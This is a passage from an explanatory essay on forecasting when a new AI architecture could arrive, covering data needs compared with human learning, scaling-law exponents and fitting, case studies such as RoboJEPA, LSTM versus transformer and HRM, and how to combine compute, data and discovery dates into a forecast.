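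Some of that prior knowledge came from the players' own childhoods and some from evolution. Patel argues that the genome, at 3 gigabytes or less, is far too small to hold anything like a frontier model's terabytes of parameters. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good signals to learn from. Those would take up few bytes, but researchers would still have to find them. A forecaster can count the time for that search as part of the wait for discovery instead of adding it to the data requirement.

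The word count also omits sensory data. The LessWrong essay estimates that a child's eyes send the brain 2.4×10^15 bits by age 12, about 15 times the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens. At the essay's rate of four bits per token, that is 600 trillion tokens. Patel puts everything a person senses by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, less than a thousandth of that figure. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much of the raw signal is useful. Patel and Steven Byrnes both point out that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else, which suggests that the volume of visual data matters little.

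Brains may also learn from less data because they are bigger. They have 100 trillion or more synapses, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. But he calculates that even infinitely many parameters would reduce a language model's data needs only about tenfold. The Chinchilla formula gives a similar figure. When a developer has split compute optimally between model size and data, removing the whole error term for model size lets the data term grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. With a data exponent of 0.28, the model then needs about 8.5 times less data, which is 1.82^(1/0.28). If the formula holds that far, size alone can't explain a 100,000-fold gap, though a different learning algorithm would have a different formula.

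In the comments on the essay, Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison. He says no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The essay argues that the gap is mostly an illusion, but its author's estimate still leaves a substantial gap in this case.

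The lifetime figures are a reasonable optimistic estimate for an algorithm that closely resembles the brain's. For other candidates, the forecaster needs to multiply those figures by a range of factors, which could run from 1 to a million.

### How fast error falls with more data

In a scaling law, the data exponent sets how fast the error due to limited data shrinks as the dataset grows. This exponent varies widely, even among transformers.

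Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured it on web text with models of up to 600 million parameters. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers to classify the sprays of particles from collisions.

| Training data | Data exponent | Extra data needed to halve the data-limited error |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, Qin and colleagues | 0.435 | 5× |
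| Text, Chinchilla | 0.28 | 12× |
| Particle collisions, Uslu and colleagues | 0.059 | about 120,000× |

The data don't determine the error floor precisely, so the particle exponent could be as high as 0.09. At that value, halving the error above the floor would take about 2,200 times more data. Uslu and colleagues call their comparison with language qualitative because the tasks and tokens are so different. They suspect that a particle carries less information than a word, but they haven't tested this.

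Their exponent was still useful for prediction. They fitted the formula to small runs, then trained five larger models, one with more than 100 times the compute of any run in the fit. All five had errors within 1% of the prediction. Once someone has trained a candidate at several sizes on the right kind of data, the forecaster may be able to extrapolate quite far. Before that, using an exponent from language for a candidate that learns from touch or video could make the estimate wrong by several orders of magnitude.

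### Repeating the data

If data is scarce, developers can train on it more than once. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study of language models found that training on the same data about four times was nearly as good as training on fresh data. The study found useful gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40.

Qin and colleagues found that the value of repetition depends on the size of the model. They replace the data term in the Chinchilla formula with

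B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η is the value of one repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total value of the extra tokens approaches a ceiling. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted values imply that endless repetition makes a corpus worth about five times its size to a model with 600 million parameters, but only about 1.5 times its size to one with 100 billion. The second figure is a long extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, repetition helps less as models get larger and need more data.

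Repetition can also do harm. Kim and colleagues found that after too many passes, models began to memorise the data and their error on new text rose. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty for overfitting that depends on model size. Bryant and Liu go further and separate the unique examples, D, from the total number of examples seen, T:

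h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The terms stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. As h increases, error rises from the unavoidable floor to the level of a model that has learned nothing. In 16 of 18 tests across images, physics and language, this formula predicted held-out runs better than older formulas did. It suits candidates whose data is expensive, because it can be used to compare the cost of another example with the cost of another pass over the existing data.

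Better training methods can get more out of each example. Kim and colleagues restricted themselves to 200 million tokens, about what Patel thinks a person gets by adulthood. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay (a penalty that discourages memorising) and averaged the outputs of several models. They estimate that with unlimited compute, these changes would match what the standard method achieves with 5.17 times more data. Even with this large improvement, 200 million tokens would be only as useful as about a billion, and frontier models train on tens of trillions.

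### Learning from video, robots and simulation

Evidence on data needs is scarcest for candidates that learn from something other than text, and much of it comes from games. The LessWrong essay describes Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside it. It was the first system to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, without playing the real game, and it did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times more data. It learned most of the effects of players' actions even when only 100 of the hours included their keyboard and mouse inputs. This is encouraging for world models, because video without recorded inputs is far more plentiful than video with them.

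EfficientZero V2, from 2024, also learns a model of its environment. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a human. Its sample efficiency ranged from better than human to very poor, depending on how soon the game gave it useful feedback.

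Results from the physical world are less impressive. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its supervised system. Both companies also train in simulators. The essay attributes much of this gap to the small computers in the cars, since a small network needs more data. That explanation doesn't obviously extend to robot arms. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate one remotely within hours, yet millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI complex, open-ended physical tasks.

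Claims that joint-embedding world models are data-efficient don't yet come with the measurements a forecaster needs. *UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as data-efficient and reports that its own model succeeds on 75.8% of planning tasks, compared with 71.2% for an earlier one. A comparison like this doesn't show how many more hours of video a model would need to reach 95%.

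Practising in a learned simulator reduces the need for real experience but takes compute. Byrnes objects to leaving the imagined practice out of comparisons with people. If a program needs 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones, he thinks the 40 million are still important for understanding how it learns. A forecaster should record both numbers, because the real games limit how soon the data can be ready, and the imagined ones add to the compute required.

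### Putting the data requirement into the forecast

If developers can generate the missing data, the compute estimate should include the compute needed to generate it and train on it. Suppose a candidate could learn from a simulator but needs 100 times as much experience as first assumed. Training would then take 100 times as much compute, plus the compute to run the simulator. If available compute grows 5× a year, the hundredfold increase would delay a compute-limited date by almost three years.

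If the data has to come from the real world, collecting it takes a minimum amount of calendar time. That time can be estimated as the experience needed, divided by the number of people or robots collecting it and by the share of their time they spend collecting. A candidate that needs 20,000 years of robot experience would take four years with 10,000 robots that each work half the time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a similar estimate for office and factory jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would collect about 300 years of experience per job. This assumes an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as people do, which Forethought expects AI researchers to have invented by then.

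More collectors don't help if each attempt depends on the result of the last. A candidate that has to learn from ten six-month attempts in sequence needs five years, whether there are 100 robots or a million.

Developers can often collect data while they wait for compute, so the forecaster should use the later of the two dates rather than add the delays. If compute would be ready in 2030 and data in 2032, the estimate is 2032. The delays add up only if collection can't begin until the compute is available, for example because the trained system has to gather its own experience.

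The data might never become available, because companies may refuse to share records of how their employees work, or because nobody does the task well enough to provide good examples. A forecaster can best represent this risk as a probability that the route fails within the forecast period, and shouldn't count it again in the "out of reach" share of the compute estimate. Forethought thinks refusals will rarely last in competitive industries, because one firm that adopts AI puts pressure on the rest.

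New architectures also face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work on transformers partly because their training data included millions of human-written posts and huge amounts of code about them. No such material would exist at first for a new architecture, so AI would be less help in developing it. Forethought expects developers to overcome this and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a period of rapid AI-driven software progress. Still, forecasters who expect AI research to shorten the development lag should assume a smaller reduction for an unfamiliar architecture.

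In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, expects full automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model predicts, and possible data bottlenecks are one of his two main reasons. The model has no separate variable for data, and its implicit assumption is that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland notes that data could be more or less of an obstacle than this assumption implies. He guesses that modelling data would lengthen the forecast "a bit", mainly in cases where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data. He kept the adjustment, in the same words, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

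A small delay is reasonable for the current approach. *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues for a much larger one, but Forethought points out that reinforcement learning kept progress going when good internet text became scarce in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise expects synthetic data and data such as images and video to be enough for the largest runs of 2030. Forecasters shouldn't apply Lifland's adjustment to a candidate that learns from robots, though. Coding has plenty of examples and programs can check many of the answers automatically, while a robot may have to drop or break an object to find out that its grip was wrong.

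## Reading the first small experiments

Once researchers have trained a candidate architecture at several sizes, the forecaster can start to replace anchors with measurements. The first scaling curve usually comes from runs thousands or millions of times smaller than the system in the forecast. How much the forecaster should trust that curve depends mostly on how the researchers designed the runs and what they compared them with.

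### Designing the runs

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing a new language architecture against an established one. Researchers train both at five compute budgets: 10^18, 3×10^18, 10^19, 3×10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. They use the same training text, tokenizer and test data for both.

At each compute budget, the researchers train models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller models more data so that every run uses the same amount of compute. The size with the lowest error should be somewhere in the middle of the range. If it is the largest or smallest, the best size probably lies outside the range. For each size, they also tune the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much data the model processes per step).

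Tuning accounts for most of the compute. One run at each compute budget would take 1.4×10^20 FLOP altogether. Training four to six model sizes at each budget raises this to between 6×10^20 and 9×10^20 FLOP, and trying 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size raises it to about 10^22. That is about a fifty-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

Wang and colleagues also allow versions that need less compute, in which the candidate reuses the baseline's learning rate and batch size, or even its model sizes. This makes sense if the candidate closely resembles the baseline. An unfamiliar architecture would be running on settings chosen for a different one, so a poor result would be much weaker evidence than a good one. The comparison can also favour the candidate, if its inventors spend months tuning it and take the baseline's settings from an old paper. A forecaster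 should check how many tuning runs each architecture got.

In the procedure's second stage, researchers train models with a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long documents. Training on the first 150 billion tokens alone takes about 9×10^20 FLOP, nine times the largest budget in the first stage. The researchers then test the models on actual tasks. They compare only finished models, because the ranking can reverse near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. Wang and colleagues also ask contributors to publish their failed trials. This helps a forecaster a great deal, since a curve from the first attempt is better evidence than the best curve from 50 attempts.

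### Fitting the curve

Researchers should fit several formulas to the same runs, because a formula can fit the middle of the range well but the ends poorly. Wang and colleagues compared the Chinchilla formula with a modified version that raises the sum of its size and data terms to a fitted power. For their two baseline architectures, the Chinchilla formula missed the best measured errors by an average of 0.48% and 0.62%, and the modified version by 0.13% and 0.11%. The Chinchilla formula was least accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, which makes it less reliable for extrapolation, since extrapolation starts from the largest budget.

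A formula with an extra adjustable number will nearly always fit the existing data better, so a close fit isn't enough to show that it will predict larger runs. Researchers usually hold out the largest runs, fit each formula to the smaller ones, and then compare its predictions with the held-out results.

Even with a good formula, the same training runs can support very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five numbers in the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method, then searched for other values that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by between 14× and 146× in the compute needed to reach a given error. With training compute growing 5× a year, that gap equals about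 one and a half to three years of growth.

Part of this spread arose because the standard method often stops before it finds the best fit. Better fitting doesn't remove the problem, because over a short range a curve with a high error floor and a steep descent looks much like one with a low floor and a gentle descent. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by 75× in compute.

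A forecaster therefore needs the range of exponents that fit the runs about equally well, the floor for each, and the size of the prediction errors on the held-out runs. A single exponent, such as 0.06, is not useful by itself. Researchers can get a rough range by refitting the curve many times, leaving out a few runs each time and letting the floor vary. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a more thorough method that finds guaranteed limits on what any nearly optimal fit would predict at a given scale.

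### Borrowing from other architectures

A team with a new architecture may have only one or two runs, which is too few to fit a scaling law with five parameters. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) tests whether such a team could borrow some of the parameters from other models. It uses results for 485 models from more than 40 families, each a single design trained at different sizes or on different amounts of data, to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws.

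Choshen and colleagues found that the fitted numbers differed dramatically between model families. Yet their predictions were often good when they took the two numbers for the effect of model size from an earlier study and fitted only the rest. For OLMo, a family of open language models, they predicted the error of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%, using only saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The method did much worse for Meta's OPT family. Predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when they started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, and by 15% when they started from a 30-billion-parameter model. The researchers consider about 4% the best accuracy anyone can expect, partly because repeating a training run with different random starting values can change the error by up to 3.5%.

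Borrowing an exponent is riskier for a candidate architecture, because the exponent may be what the forecaster most needs to learn. If it comes from transformers, the candidate will appear to improve at the transformer's rate whatever its real behaviour, and its own run will only set the height of the curve. The forecaster can make better use of borrowed exponents by repeating the calculation with several from other families to get a starting range, then narrowing that range as the candidate's own runs come in.

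A small team can also get more out of each run by using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Choshen and colleagues found that their predictions improved substantially when they used checkpoints as well as the finished model, as long as they discarded roughly the first 10% of training. Large models were usually more informative than small ones, but one anomalous run could ruin a fit, so several small models were sometimes a better use of compute than one large one. Checkpoints are less reliable for ranking two architectures than for fitting one architecture's curve, given the late reversals that Wang and colleagues warn about.

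### RoboJEPA gets a curve

In October 2026, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reported the first scaling law with a tested extrapolation for joint-embedding world models. Its models predict what a robot's cameras will show after the robot moves. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into an abstract summary, and the model predicts the next summary from the past summaries and the robot's actions. To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The predictor is a transformer, so the novelty is in what it learns to predict.

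The models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and training took from 2×10^19 to 9.5×10^22 FLOP, a range of almost four orders of magnitude. The data consisted of 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 23 public collections covering 12 kinds of robot. To save compute, the researchers ran the long middle part of training once for each model size and branched off short final phases at different points, so each long run produced several finished models.

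They measured how far the predicted summaries were from the real ones over nine future steps, in scenes the models had never seen, some from a real robot and some from simulated kitchens. They kept the lowest error at each level of compute, fitted four formulas to these errors for models of up to 2 billion parameters, and checked the formulas' predictions against the models with 4 and 8 billion.

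| Formula | Miss on held-out models, real robot | Miss on held-out models, simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard power law | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken neural scaling law, which allows the slope to change | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified neural scaling law, a more general form | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law won on both. It is

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

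and differs from the standard law in that the exponent changes steadily as compute grows. In the simulated kitchens, the fitted values make avoidable error fall with an exponent of about 0.18 around 10^20 FLOP and about 0.37 around 10^22.

The errors themselves were around 0.2, so all four laws look accurate, but they lead to very different forecasts. For the simulated kitchens, the standard law has a floor of 0.075 and the second-order law has a floor of 0.171, yet the two curves are less than 0.01 apart at the largest run. At 10^25 FLOP, about 100 times the compute of that run, the standard law predicts an error of 0.137, still well above its floor, while the second-order law predicts 0.172, almost at its floor. Someone who had fitted only the standard law would have expected large gains from extra compute that probably wouldn't help.

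The higher floor may not be due to the architecture. Zholus and colleagues trained on the same fixed data several times and think much further progress would require more varied data. They didn't measure how the error falls as the dataset grows, so the curve gives no data exponent. They also kept the encoder unchanged throughout. Which encoder they used mattered, because the scaling was predictable with this one but not with an earlier version.

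The study also lacks an equally tuned rival. Zholus and colleagues tested two other robot models, but those took written instructions instead of a picture and were trained differently. On a real robot, the largest RoboJEPA succeeded in 50% of attempts to lift an object and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it. One of the other models scored 0% and 53% on the same tasks. The researchers sensibly treat these scores as context, since the differences could come from the architecture, the data or the form of the instructions.

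Prediction error did track success on simple tasks, such as moving the arm to a given position. On a task where the arm had to get around an obstacle, small models often beat larger ones, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The researchers then changed the last phase of training so that models practised predicting ten steps ahead instead of two, with sharper images, and larger models became reliably better. But the new training used more compute per step and was worthwhile only above about 10^21 FLOP. A team limited to 10^20 FLOP would have tried it and dropped it. In another task, pushing an object towards a target, no model succeeded below about 10^22 FLOP.

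### How small differences in the exponent grow

A method can lose at 10^20 FLOP and win at 10^22 whenever its error falls faster with compute. The same applies to whole architectures. Suppose a baseline and a candidate have the same error floor and tie at some compute C₀. The baseline's exponent is 0.05 and the candidate's is α. If the baseline trains with compute C, the candidate matches it with a smaller or larger amount, C′, that satisfies

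(C′/C₀)^(-α) = (C/C₀)^(-0.05)

The compute-equivalent gain is C/C′, which works out as

gain = (C/C₀)^(1 − 0.05/α)

| Candidate's exponent α | Gain when C is 100 times C₀ | Gain when C is a million times C₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.2-fold loss | 32-fold loss |
| 0.05 | none | none |
| 0.06 | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.07 | 3.7-fold | 52-fold |

If researchers report an exponent of 0.06 ± 0.01, the gain at a million times C₀ could be anywhere from nothing to 52-fold. If compute grows 5× a year, a 52-fold gain equals almost two and a half years of that growth.

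The table fixes the baseline's compute. If the candidate's compute is fixed at a million times C₀ instead, the baseline would need 16 times as much compute to match a candidate with an exponent of 0.06, and about 250 times as much to match one with 0.07. Both measures are valid, but a forecaster comparing gains from different studies has to check which one each study used.

A candidate can also start out behind. If it needs three times as much compute as the baseline at C₀ and its exponent is 0.06, it catches up when the baseline's compute reaches about 700 times C₀. A test that covers only two orders of magnitude of compute would end with the candidate still behind.

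These differences are hard to see in small runs. When both architectures go from C₀ to 100 times C₀, an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05 leaves the candidate with only 4.5% less avoidable error. If half of the total error is avoidable, the total differs by a little over 2%, which is less than the random variation of up to 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues report. Careful experiments can be much more precise. Wang and colleagues fitted all their baseline runs to within about a quarter of a percent on average, which should be enough to reveal a difference of this size.

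### The transformer and the LSTM

The best-measured growing gap is between the transformer and the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They used the same web text and tokens for both and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring avoidable error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives a gap of about 77×. This is reasonably close to two other estimates of the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, one of 60× and another of 20× to 50× for runs of around 10^19 FLOP.

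Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four of the main refinements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version, so the benefit of the refinements hardly depended on scale. A small test would have measured that benefit well, but it would have badly underestimated the benefit of moving from LSTMs to transformers. Several earlier studies also found that changing the architecture or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) made little difference to the exponent. For most candidates, it is therefore reasonable to start by assuming an exponent similar to the baseline's.

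The transformer was already well ahead in the smallest comparison, so these experiments would not have misled anyone about which architecture was better. The fitted curves meet only at about 10^13 FLOP, which is far too little compute to train a useful language model. The results show how a small test can understate the better architecture's advantage, but they don't include a case where the eventual winner started out behind.

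The 77× figure also depends on a long extrapolation. On the fitted curves, a gap of that size corresponds to an LSTM run of roughly 5×10^19 FLOP, while the experiments only went up to about 10^18. The quoted uncertainty in the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, but it covers just the fit of the line to the points, not the possibility that better settings would have given a different line.

That possibility is serious for the LSTM. A two-layer version scaled worse than the one-layer version, so the exponent depends on design details. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and say a full search at every size might improve their result.

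They also tested how much their estimate of total algorithmic progress up to 2023 (3,360×) depends on the exponents. When they widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25% and kept the error at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the estimate ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured error fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.2 million×. A forecaster who varies an exponent should therefore check that the new curve still passes through the data.

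### Comparisons across many architectures

The main source for cases where the ranking really did reverse is an earlier study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted text, then trained it further on question answering and other language tasks.

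The original transformer improved fastest with scale, although other architectures beat it at particular sizes. For example, the small version of the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored 66.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks, while the small original transformer scored 65.3. At the largest size, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the Evolved Transformer scored 78.3 and the original scored 81.5.

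Performer uses a form of attention that takes less compute. Growing it from about 220 million parameters to about 740 million improved its text prediction by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, got worse as it grew.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the new architectures. Tay and colleagues trained every model with the same optimiser for the same number of steps, closely following a recipe from an earlier transformer project. They also didn't look for the best split between model size and data at each compute budget. The largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, did worse than the next size down, and they warn that they had scaled it badly. By the estimates Gundlach and colleagues collected, mixture-of-experts models have since proved about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

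Later results are further evidence that alternatives to attention that use less compute can scale. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8×10^18 and 8.5×10^22 FLOP. For any amount of compute in that range, xLSTM had the lower error. Its recurrent layers need less compute than attention, so the same amount of compute can train a bigger model.

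This experiment is far larger than Gundlach's, but xLSTM's developers ran it. They trained both architectures with a recipe adapted from an earlier xLSTM, and their baseline transformer used the 2023 Llama 2 design. Their main tests also used fairly long sequences of 8,192 tokens, which favours recurrent layers. An up-to-date transformer with its own training recipe might close some of the gap.

Hybrids offer further evidence that doesn't depend on one team. Wang and colleagues describe them as a mainstream choice for language models, and in Qwen3.5, one of their two baselines, three of every four layers are a low-compute recurrent type. So Performer's failure in 2022 was a poor guide to the broader family of ideas, though it was informative about Performer itself. A forecaster who sees a disappointing first curve should lower the odds for that version of the architecture much more than the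 odds for the underlying idea.

### What good results can hide

A candidate can also look better in small tests than it is. Tay and colleagues found models that predicted text well but did badly on downstream tasks. Their largest lightweight convolution model, which mixes information only between nearby tokens, had 2.3 billion parameters and predicted text as well as a transformer with 223 million. But it scored 64.1 on SuperGLUE, while the transformer scored 74.0. Tay and colleagues suggest that these tasks often require comparing two separate passages, which convolutions aren't equipped to do. A forecast based on prediction error alone would have rated the two models equally.

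Testing small models on hard tasks doesn't fully solve this, because the models may all score close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving models hints of varying strength, fitting one curve to the scores at every hint level, and using that curve to predict how larger models would do with no hints. The method has worked on existing families of models, but to use it on a new architecture, the forecaster would have to assume that hints help in a similarly regular way.

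Small tests can miss useful techniques too. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) reports that rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode token positions in large language models, gave no improvement in very small ones. Researchers who combine small gains can instead overestimate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from a series of improvements, they got 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×.

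Weak baselines are probably the most common reason to overrate a new architecture, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) shows how much a better comparison can change the assessment. Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published HRM in June 2025. Sapient modelled its two parts, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", on how the brain processes information at different speeds. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. Posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views.

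ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, ran its own tests of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

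Most of HRM's performance came from feeding its answer back into itself and refining it several times, a feature that had received much less attention. Adding a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Refinement mattered more during training than when the model was solving puzzles.

ARC Prize also found that HRM's skills were less general than its score suggested. Its training data included the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, but not their answers. When the researchers trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% for the full version. It also relied on an identification number for each puzzle, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose number it hadn't seen in training.

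Two academic groups found no advantage from HRM's hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced the two four-layer parts with a single eight-layer one. This version did as well or slightly better, and it trained in under two hours instead of more than four. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with several other networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles. A transformer with no hierarchy that repeatedly refined its answer solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Networks that went through the puzzle only once got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

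HRM's refinement tends to settle on the first stable answer it reaches, even when that answer is false, according to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026). Correcting for this improved HRM's scores considerably, so the original scores may understate what repeated refinement can do.

None of this provides a scaling curve. The tests all concern small puzzle solvers, and as *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) points out, the original HRM couldn't generate text. The Universal Transformer used a similar loop of repeated refinement in 2018, and it was one of the architectures that Tay and colleagues found difficult to scale. To find out whether the loop would help a large model, researchers would have to train looped and ordinary transformers at several sizes, with equal compute and tuning.

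## Combining the estimates into a range of dates

A new architecture can lead to advanced AI only when someone has found the idea and developed it, and developers have enough compute to train it at full scale. Researchers can look for the idea while data centres grow, so the forecaster takes the later of the two dates instead of adding the delays:

arrival of the new architecture = the later of (today + W + L) and C

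W is the discovery wait, L is the development lag, and C is the date when the available compute reaches the required amount. Suppose that today is the start of 2027, W is nine years and L is five, so the idea is fully developed in 2041. The architecture then arrives in 2041 if C is 2034, but not until 2048 if C is 2048. In the second case, having the idea earlier would not make the architecture arrive sooner.

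If a candidate needs unusual data, the formula includes a third date, when the data will be ready, and the candidate arrives at the latest of the three. The lag shouldn't include time spent waiting for chips, because C already covers that. The formula also assumes that developers can finish the rest of the work on smaller runs. If the largest runs are likely to reveal new problems, some development has to happen after C, and the forecaster should add a year or two to C.

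Advanced AI arrives by whichever route is first:

arrival of advanced AI = the earliest of the arrival dates for all routes

Adding a requirement to a route can only delay that route, but another route can only bring advanced AI forward. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the possibility of other routes to argue against Cotra's forecast, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. He argued that if deep learning wouldn't produce advanced AI until the 2050s, people working hard on new paradigms would probably find one before then. Either way, advanced AI would come sooner than she estimated. His argument requires only that someone is fairly likely to find a new paradigm in time, whatever it turns out to be.

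### Turning compute into years

The time until C is the compute gap divided by the yearly growth in compute, both measured in orders of magnitude. If available compute already exceeds the requirement, C is today, and the forecast date depends only on the wait and the lag.

At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten gives, a gap of five orders of magnitude takes about five years to close. But part of that growth comes from better algorithms, which researchers developed mainly for the current approach. Some of these gains, such as cleaner data, might carry over to a very different architecture, but a faster attention layer wouldn't help an architecture that doesn't use attention. If none of the algorithmic gains carry over, growth falls to 3.6-fold a year and the same gap takes nine years to close. If half of the gains carry over, measured in orders of magnitude,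 closing the gap takes a little over six years.

The same issue affects the starting point, because Cotra's estimates are for the algorithms of 2020. Six years of threefold annual gains would reduce the compute requirement by a factor of about 730, but only for systems that can use those gains. Nobody can improve an undiscovered algorithm, so it is safer to count only growth in physical compute until the discovery. After that, the candidate's own algorithms may improve quickly, because early versions are often easy to improve.

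Growth in compute probably won't stay constant either. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and then by 0.3 orders of magnitude (about a doubling) a year.

| Gap in orders of magnitude | Closes if growth stays at 1 a year | Closes if growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028.0 | 2028.0 |
| 5 | 2032.0 | 2034.3 |
| 9 | 2036.0 | 2047.7 |

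The small and large gaps are each four orders of magnitude from the middle one, but the slowdown makes the dates at which they close unevenly spaced. The small gap closes about six years before the middle one, and the large gap closes more than 13 years after it. If fast growth ended two years sooner, at the end of 2028, the gap of five orders of magnitude would close in 2039 instead of 2034.3.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found the same pattern when they estimated the effect of a slowdown on the current approach in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. If the growth rate of compute halves, so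 does the growth rate of the time horizon.

If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own projections of its spending, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years, because less of the progress towards that harder milestone would happen before the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and they assume that AI's own work doesn't speed up research. METR's later evidence from Anthropic suggests that it already does, so the actual delays could be shorter. A forecaster who thinks compute growth will slow should still ask whether algorithmic progress would slow too, because reducing only the 3.6 in the 10.7-fold rate means assuming that the threefold algorithmic gain would continue.

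The AI Futures Project expects the same effect on its own forecasts. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the range of dates, the project replied that it probably would, but that the range could widen if progress looked slower than expected. More of the remaining progress would then fall in years when compute and the research workforce are growing slowly, which spreads the same uncertainty over more years.

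### Monte Carlo simulation

A forecaster with a range for every input can combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from the forecaster's distribution for that input, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. If 15% of the runs produce a date before 2035, the forecast is a 15% chance of arrival by then. With 10,000 runs, random sampling typically shifts that figure by less than half a percentage point, so nearly all the error comes from the distributions and the formula.

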